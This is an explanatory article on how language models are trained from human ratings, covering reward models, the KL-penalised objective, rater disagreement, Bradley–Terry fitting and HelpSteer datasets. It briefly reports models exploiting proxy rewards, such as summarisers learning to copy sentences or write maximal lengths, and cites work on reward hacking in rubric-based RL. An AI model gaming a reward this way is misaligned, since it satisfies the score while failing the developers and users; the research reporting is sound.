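# Training language models on human ratings for factual correctness and logical flow

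## How a language model is trained on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare or score a sample of answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well under the reward model. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies used RLHF to turn programs that only continued a text into assistants that answer questions. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

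RLHF suits tasks where quality is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise. A programmer can write a test for whether the answer to a sum is 42, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an explanation of a tax rule is accurate, complete and well argued. Still, a person who reads two explanations can usually pick the better one. RLHF turns many such choices into a score that an algorithm can train the model to increase. How well this works depends largely on whether the score rises because the facts are right and the reasoning holds, or because the answers have other qualities that tend to please raters.

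### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model is first pretrained, without any ratings, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models. A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later training stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

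The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the standard recipe. However, the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless wrong synonym, since both are departures from the human text, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out. Good answers are also slow to write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one.

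Developers usually collect ratings by asking people to choose between two answers, but ratings can take other forms, such as a score from 1 to 7 or a mark on the sentence that contains an error. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so labellers can produce many comparisons with little effort.

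Developers train the reward model on these comparisons. They typically start with a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it so that the answer people preferred tends to get the higher number. The trained model can score any answer to any prompt, including answers no person has read.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and score. At this stage, researchers call the language model the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage. Because people don't rate answers during this process, the policy learns what they want only through the reward model. The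 score is therefore a proxy reward, which stands in for the intended quality, meaning what the developers actually want from an answer. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of its 2020 summarisation work, describes the reward model as "only a proxy for human preferences", because it was trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries.

### The objective

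If training raised the score and did nothing else, the policy would be free to drift towards any text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers guard against this with a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. The full objective is:

maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The policy is π, and π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. E[ ] denotes the average over the training prompts and the policy's answers to them. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x), the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the same answer.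 The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for diverging from the starting model.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become four times as likely as the starting model to give some answer. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the answer's reward is reduced by about 0.14. If the policy has become 80,000 times as likely to give the answer, the reduction is about 1.13, and an answer that scored 1.0 ends up with a reward of about −0.13. Stiennon and colleagues included this penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

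The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy gives every answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and their scores differ by 0.5, the best policy makes the higher-scoring answer about 1.6 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 148 times as likely when β is 0.1. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, the best policy does too, whatever the answer's score.

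In that sense, RLHF reweights what a model could already produce. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly says that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities its predecessor GPT-3 already had, and that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert thinks this description fits light training recipes better than recent ones, which use a much larger share of the compute for reinforcement learning.

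In practice, most training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a separate network, the value model, to predict the reward. It raises the probability of tokens that did better than predicted and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt from the policy and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so it needs no value model.

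### From summaries to assistants

Lambert traces the modern form of the method to experiments in 2017, in which people chose between clips of a program playing Atari games, and dates its first use on language models to 2019. In 2020 work on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the improvement came from length, because labellers tended to like longer summaries and the trained models learned to write the longest ones the task allowed. By OpenAI's figures, correcting for length reduced the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries from 70% to 65%, so most of the gain remained.

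InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the wide range of prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. Training on general preference therefore improved this kind of factual accuracy. The ratings came from about 40 contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues note that the result reflects the preferences of that group and the researchers who instructed them. ChatGPT followed later the same year, trained with the same methods but slightly different data collection.

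Also in 2022, Anthropic kept collecting new ratings for its assistant and retrained its models on them roughly every week. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold conversations with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which produced a separate set of data on harm. The team mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It wrote in a footnote that it believed techniques other than pure human feedback may work better for making models honest.

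### How much of the work people still do

In the 2022 systems, nearly all of the reward came from people's choices, through the reward model. That share has since fallen a good deal. The first big reduction came when Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels of harmful outputs with labels generated by a model using a written list of principles. Lambert now describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training", which means all the training done after pretraining.

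Mathematics and programming have largely moved to automatic checks. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the check supplies the reward where a program can compare the answer with a known solution, while recent work on open-ended tasks has turned to rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a language model applies one by one before a formula combines the results into a score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites several recent laboratory reports that use rubrics, model graders or program-based rewards in large-scale training.

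For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek used simple rules and test cases on tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it dropped the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation. Instead, the model being trained graded answers against rubrics, and DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to improve its grading and answering together. According to the report, this took "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

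*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses human preferences between pairs of answers to train two models, one that writes rubrics and one that grades answers by them. A rubric earns a reward when grading with it ranks the two answers in the same order as the person did. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a model for creative writing without human preference data and used people only to evaluate the result. They preferred the trained model's writing to the starting model's 70.5% of the time.

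Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so the share of the reward that comes from people is not public for ChatGPT or Claude. The published recipes suggest that people now supply very little of the reward in mathematics and code and a shrinking part of it in open-ended writing, where they still judge some of the results and help train some of the graders. Switching to rubrics does not remove the basic difficulty that a reward only approximates the quality it is meant to measure. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rubric-based rewards "remain proxy objectives".

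### One score, two faults

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* lists several drawbacks of reward models fitted to preferences, including that they can be opaque. An example from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem. A model is asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. It answers that water takes longer to boil there, and adds that "the reason" is that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitudes.

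The first sentence is false. At 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C, so water that starts at 20 °C has to warm by 70 degrees instead of 80, and it boils sooner on the same stove. (Food does take longer to cook in it, which may be the source of the mistake.) The second sentence is right about the temperature, but the inference from it to the first sentence is invalid, because a lower boiling point is a reason to expect water to boil sooner.

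Falsehood and invalid inference are separate faults, and small changes to the answer produce every combination of them:

| Answer | Conclusion | Stated reason | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes longer, because water boils at a lower temperature there | false | true | no |
| It takes longer, because water boils at a higher temperature there | false | false | yes |
| It is quicker, because the air is colder there | true | true | no |
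| It is quicker, because water boils at a lower temperature there | true | true | yes |

In Wu and colleagues' example, the original answer receives a single preference reward of −0.35. A reward model could produce that number by penalizing only the false conclusion, only the faulty reasoning, or any mixture of the two. The human rating behind such a score may be just as ambiguous. If a rater prefers the last answer in the table to the first, the preference doesn't show which fault mattered, because the first answer has both faults and the last has neither. Comparing the first answer with the third would isolate the effect of the false conclusion, but two answers sampled from a model will seldom differ in just one respect.

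A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons could learn to penalise both factual errors and poor logical flow. But it combines them into a single score, along with whatever it has learned about tone, length and layout, so a gain on one of these can offset a loss on another. When GRPO uses one score per answer, every token in the answer gets the same training signal, so a bad score makes the true sentence about boiling temperature less likely as well as the false one. PPO's value model can in principle assign different credit to different tokens, but it has to infer those differences from scores for whole answers.

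Wu and colleagues propose separate scores for separate kinds of error. In their illustration, the first sentence gets −0.5 for factual correctness and the second gets +0.5, so only the sentence containing the falsehood is penalized for it. The scores still do not penalize the bad inference. Both sentences get +0.3 for relevance, the category that also covers incoherence, and no score applies to the words "the reason is".

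## What a human rating measures

A reward model learns from what raters record, which is usually a preference rather than a finding of fact. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. That choice could mean that the rater liked the answer, that the rater believed it was correct, or that it was correct. All three were probably true here, since Ramaphosa was president.

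Raters can choose the same false answer for different reasons. Suppose an answer falsely claims that water takes longer to boil at high altitude. One rater may believe the claim after waiting for pasta to cook in the mountains. Another may know it is false but still prefer the answer to one that refuses to address the question. A third may have no view on the physics and choose the answer because it reads well. The recorded choice is the same in each case, so the reward model gets the same training example.

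### The instructions

Developers use written instructions to try to control what a rating means. In a 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers score summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7 on four criteria. For each criterion, the last column below gives a fault that the definition allows even in a summary with the top score.

| Criterion | What earns a 7 | A fault that a 7 permits |
|---|---|---|
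| Coverage | All the important information needed to understand the situation | An invented detail |
| Accuracy | No incorrect statements or misleading implications, judged against the post | A falsehood that the post itself contains |
| Coherence | Perfectly clear when read on its own | A conclusion that does not follow |
| Overall quality | An excellent representation of the post | Whatever the labeller considers minor |

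Accuracy here means that the post supports the summary, whether or not the summary is true. Suppose a post says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A summary that repeats this can score 7. A summary that corrects it to Canberra can score at most 5, the maximum for any summary that adds to the post or contradicts it, even slightly. Coherence means clear, readable English, and none of the four criteria covers logical validity.

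The reward model learned from comparisons rather than from these scores. Labellers picked the better of two summaries and marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues gave them a list of qualities that put accuracy third, after essence and clarity and before purpose, concision and style. They asked labellers to give more weight to the earlier qualities but said that no fixed rule settled the trade-offs.

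For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues defined three criteria. A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task, which includes using clear language and not rambling. A truthful answer contains accurate information and does not mislead. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer rejects the premise, and "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading. A harmless answer does not hurt people or damage property, institutions or the environment. The team measured truthfulness instead of honesty because judging honesty requires comparing an answer with what the model "believes", which they could not observe.

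Labellers put helpfulness first when they produced InstructGPT's training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Even then, they were told to prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful and the stakes were low. Because helpfulness came first in training, the ratings behind the reward model could favour a helpful answer with an error over a correct but less helpful one. InstructGPT still invented information less often than GPT-3, which suggests that helpfulness and truthfulness often went together. The labellers also had to guess what the people who wrote the prompts wanted.

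### How often raters agree

In the summarisation data, two labellers picked the same summary 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. The researchers agreed with each other about as often, at 73% on one subset. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Ouyang and colleagues report 73% agreement among the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77% among a separate group.

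Some of the disagreement between raters is about whether the difference between two answers is large enough to prefer one. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. The researchers dropped one person who agreed less with the rest. The remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 63% of disagreements between two raters, one called a tie and the other preferred one of the answers.

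People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and the task differs from OpenAI's, but this rate is no higher than the agreement between different people in OpenAI's studies. A fair amount of what looks like a difference in taste may be people judging inconsistently.

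### The factual errors that crowdworkers miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came close to measuring liking, belief and correctness separately. One group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, based on how happy they imagined they would be to receive it. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error each answer contained. In a second experiment, the researchers also checked a subset of answers themselves.

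The first experiment covered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four models and by humans. Hosking and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the marked errors. The weight for each kind of error was the expected drop in score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight. Factual errors and "inconsistency", their term for misrepresenting information in the request, had much smaller weights. Four kinds of error received no weight, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the result does not show that people are indifferent to, say, harmful content.

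Factual errors may have received a low weight because the people giving overall scores did not mind them or because they did not notice them. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations, because other people had marked the errors. The second experiment suggests that the people giving overall scores did not notice the errors.

In that experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models an instruction, hidden from the crowdworkers, to answer in either a cautious or an assertive tone. They then compared how often crowdworkers marked a factual error with how often they found one themselves:

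| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate in ordinary answers, more than half their rate in cautious answers and less than a tenth in assertive ones. Assertive answers were the most accurate according to the crowdworkers but the least accurate according to the researchers, so a developer who relied on the crowdworkers' marks to choose a tone would have picked the worst one.

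The researchers checked only 300 examples for each kind of error, were testing their own hypothesis, and describe their labels as not strictly unbiased. The figures also exclude refusals, which became much more common under the cautious instruction. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 2.2% and 24.6%. Not every quality of the text had this effect. Complex vocabulary made little difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers marked, and tone made no significant difference to how often they marked an answer as contradicting itself, the listed error closest to a fault in logic.

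The effort of checking answers probably explains part of the gap. A rater can spot a refusal at a glance but has to run a search to catch a wrong date in step four of a guide. The instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking both answers for every kind of error.

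Raters' general impressions of an answer also affected which errors they marked. Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the prompt. People who checked for errors first gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely. Instructions to check for errors first can therefore make a rating depend less on how much the rater likes an answer and more on whether they believe it is correct, but they don't help with errors the rater fails to spot.

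If raters reward assertiveness, RLHF could make models more assertive. Overall scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, but assertive answers may have been better in other ways too. At a given overall score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere trained on preference scores without RLHF. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since the two models differ in more than their use of RLHF.

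### A summariser that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues saw raters' habits shape a trained model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human choices, each for the best of four summaries. They told labellers to favour useful and accurate summaries and to count information that was not in the source as a fault, but did not mention copying.

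The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They slightly preferred an even simpler program that copied the first three sentences of the source, choosing it over the trained model by 55% to 45% on posts and 60% to 40% on articles.

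One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each type and judged 26 and 29 of the trained model's to be accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model that had only imitated human summaries. The ratings therefore worked for accuracy, but this does not explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers mainly checked for copying because they could do it quickly, since it is very easy to see whether a sentence appears in the source. They concluded that labellers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

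The agreement figures fit that account. When choosing one of four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time and two labellers agreed 46% of the time, where chance would give 25%. For a researcher and a labeller, the paper reports 38% agreement in an appendix and 46% in the main text, both well below the 61% between researchers.

The 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues was partly a response to this. The researchers trained labellers before they started, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. On one subset of the data, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. Close supervision can evidently get labellers to apply the researchers' standards, but it cannot correct mistakes that both groups make.

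### Expertise, time, tools and working conditions

Hiring experts may not make ratings consistent. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 model answers to mental-health prompts on eight factors, using shared instructions and a calibrated rubric. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 would mean that the raters' scores matched perfectly and researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. Their disagreement was also systematic, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one said they put safety first, another said they put keeping the person engaged first, and the third said they gave more weight to cultural context.

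Three people are a small sample, and other clinicians have agreed much more closely. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental-health chatbots, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between practising clinicians who used its rubric to rate the same simulated conversations. The rubric's developers had narrowed its questions and arranged them in a flow chart. The two studies used different statistics and materials, so comparing them can't show why agreement differed. One plausible explanation is that experts can agree on specific questions about safety even when they disagree about what a good answer is.

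Depth of expertise also affects how readily people defer. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts judged whether parts of long answers were relevant. When a language model disagreed, they saw its verdict and reasons and could keep or change their own view. Experts in a related area switched to the model's verdict significantly more often than those who knew the topic in depth.

Recent evidence on time pressure is more indirect. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people who compared answers to coding prompts called the work exhausting, and several said they had skimmed parts of long answers and relied on rules of thumb. Their agreement was 94% on the original prompts and 40% on longer, personalised versions, although both figures come from a few dozen comparisons. In the personalised task, people also had to judge on behalf of an imagined user, so length was not the only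 difficulty.

Fact-checking tools can help or mislead raters depending on what they display, and a tool that states a wrong conclusion can lead every rater to the same mistake. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged the accuracy of sentences with various kinds of help from an AI model. When the model's verdict was wrong, raters who saw it along with the model's evidence and reasoning did worse than with no help. Showing only the evidence or only search results did not have this effect. But raters who saw only search results also did no better when the model was right, so they may have ignored the results.

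*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress or distressing material may change what raters reward. For example, someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse might start to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together. This is so far only a proposal. The paper contains no data from raters, and its evidence for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, a related but different job.

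Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that would look for traces of the hypothesized effect in finished models. It would give each model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It would then measure, among other things, how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much it validates them relative to redirecting the user to practical help. The hypothesis predicts a marked difference on distressing prompts and little difference on neutral ones. Such a pattern could have other causes, including deliberate design, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their planned pilot would test the measures, not the cause. Testing directly whether preferences change as a rater's exposure grows would require records that only the companies hold.

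### Random error and shared bias

Some evidence supports the view that errors in ratings are only random noise, which averages out over tens of thousands of comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority view of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Independent random errors would produce nearly the same result. If everyone picked the better summary 83% of the time, any two people would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would agree with another person 78% of the time. Removing labellers with poor agreement rates did not improve the reward model, so even fairly unreliable ratings seem to have contained useful information.

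But averaging removes only errors that point in different directions. Suppose raters compare a correct, cautious answer with a wrong, assertive one. If their errors are random, each might pick the correct answer with probability 0.60. Now suppose that the assertive tone lowers that probability to 0.45 for everyone. The table shows how often the majority picks the correct answer, assuming that raters decide independently:

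| Number of raters | Random error only (0.60 each) | With shared bias (0.45 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Adding more raters makes the majority almost certain to be right when their errors are random, but almost certain to be wrong when they have the shared bias.

A bias can matter even if it affects only some ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the average preference as p₀ + f·δ, where p₀ is the probability of preferring an answer without the bias, f is the share of ratings the bias affects, and δ is the size of the shift in those ratings. If a fifth of ratings shift by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. With 100 ratings, the standard error is 5 points, which is too large to detect the shift reliably. With 10,000 ratings, it is half a point, so the shift is clear, but the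 data don't show that a bias caused it, and a reward model will fit it like any other preference.

When raters work under shared conditions, a large group provides less information than its size suggests. In one example, 1,000 people work in clusters of 200, and ratings within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1. Their ratings provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has directly measured that correlation among RLHF raters.

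The psychiatrists' disagreement fits neither column of the table, because their errors, if they are errors, were neither random nor shared by the whole group. Averaging the ratings of many such experts would give a stable score, but the score would depend on how many experts with each view the developer hired.

Agreement rates cannot reveal a shared bias. Two raters who each pick the correct answer 80% of the time will agree 68% of the time, and so will two raters who each pick it 20% of the time. Hosking and colleagues could see the effect of assertive tone only because they had checked the facts themselves.

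## How a reward model is fitted to ratings

When a rater prefers answer A to answer B, the record contains that choice but no score for either answer. The standard method for deriving scores from such choices comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things by comparing them in pairs.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that higher-scoring answers are more likely to be chosen. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is:

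P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves an expression that contains only the difference between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))) ) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the probability of preferring A is 1/(1 + 0.45), or about 0.69.

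Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. Each pair then contributes this loss:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer. That probability is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 0.69 if the rater chose B, so the less likely choice changes the scores more. If 69% of raters choose A, the changes cancel out and the scores stay 0.8 apart.

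The gap between two scores therefore reflects how consistently people choose one answer, which may have little to do with how much better it is. If nine raters in ten reject an answer because of a misspelled name, the fitted gap is ln(9), or about 2.2. If only six in ten notice a dangerous error in a drug dose and reject the answer, the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.4. The reward model also learns any bias the raters share. If they pick a correct, cautious answer over a wrong, assertive one only 45% of the time, the model scores the wrong answer 0.2 higher.

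Liu, Shi and Sun point out that pairwise choices can identify only differences in reward. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 fit the data exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4, and the added constant can be different for every prompt. A tax answer that scores 1.2 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 0.9. There is also no score that marks an answer as true or good enough, since two false answers can be 0.8 apart, as can two true ones. Policy training only has to compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

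In a typical reward model, the underlying language model condenses the prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model). The new last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the answer's score. If the lists stayed fixed, fitting the weights would be an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the lists for the two answers being compared. In practice, developers train the whole network, so the lists change during training too.

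### Scoring named qualities

The alternative is to have people score each answer directly and train the reward model to predict their scores. For *HelpSteer*, a project of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 200 people score 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and on four qualities that might explain it. The follow-up, *HelpSteer2*, used stronger models to write most of the answers and had at least three people score each one. It ended up with 21,362 scored answers after discarding about half of the ratings.

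| Quality | Definition | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | All pertinent facts, no errors | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | Consistent, clear expression | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | Intellectual depth | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

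(Agreement is a weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.)

Correctness here covers completeness as well as truth, so an answer can lose marks for leaving out a fact even if everything it says is true. Coherence, in the sense used in OpenAI's summarisation criteria, does not cover logical validity.

The HelpSteer2 team explains the shift between the two datasets by noting that nearly all the newer answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, which left factual accuracy to distinguish them. This seems plausible, because a quality that barely varies cannot explain much. The lower figure for coherence therefore does not mean that people had stopped caring about it. The 0.94 for correctness needs more caution, because the same people gave both scores and their general impression of an answer may have affected both, as it seems to have done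 for Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers.

A reward model trained on these data outputs five numbers instead of one. Its loss is the squared error, so predicting 2.4 for an answer that people scored 3 gives a loss of 0.36. The predictions use the same scale as the ratings, on which 4 is perfectly helpful and 0 is not helpful at all. To get a single score for benchmark tests, HelpSteer2 searched for the weights that performed best. For its larger model, these were 0.74 for correctness, 0.3 for helpfulness and −0.33 for verbosity. The weights for coherence and complexity were between these extremes. Using the helpfulness prediction alone lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, as one would expect if helpfulness and correctness scores are nearly the same.

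No public dataset had both scores and choices for the same answers, so it was hard to tell which make the better training data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) filled this gap in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by releasing raters' choices between HelpSteer2 answers, which already had scores. Raters picked the better answer in each pair and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The team removed pairs on which raters disagreed too much, leaving 7,118, and trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

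The team tested the reward models on *RewardBench* (2024), a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would succeed half the time.

| Training method | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, using only which answer won | 91.5% |
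| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry with a scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Bradley–Terry with a scaled loss, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7% |

The margin and scaled versions use the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Suppose a rater called A much better in the earlier example, where the scores are 1.2 and 0.4. The scaled version multiplies the loss by 3, from 0.37 to 1.11. The margin version subtracts 3 from the difference before applying σ, which raises the loss to about 2.3 and pushes the scores towards a gap of at least 3.

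The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points, or roughly nine of the 2,985 prompts, which is effectively a tie. Ignoring the strength of the preference lowered the score more than choosing the wrong method did. The two kinds of data also contain somewhat different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which may be why training on both worked best. After one more adjustment, the combined model reached 94.1%, the highest score on the benchmark at the time. It gave the benchmark's answers scores from −33.5 to 2.65, which are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

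### Reward models that write out a judgement

Both kinds of reward model produce numbers without explanations. HelpSteer2-Preference also includes raters' written explanations, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained models to write such an explanation and then name the better answer. These models scored 88.1%, lower than the 90.0% reached by a model that learned only to name the better answer. The team cautions that it had only about 6,600 examples, all in free-form prose.

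Later generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict, do much better. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matches the human choice. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on RM-Bench, a benchmark that contains subtle errors and distracting differences in style. The best model scored 87.1%, compared with about 70% for two reward models that output only a score.

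The written assessments also show when a verdict is right for a bad reason. In one case, a user wants advertisements for something called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters and the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress. Human experts preferred response B. They noted that response A never mentions "Tips", uses unsuitable hashtags and exceeds the limit, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but it did not count the characters. It based its choice on B's label "Under 100 Characters", its emojis and the clear separation of its options. The larger o3 also chose B and found three of the experts' four points.

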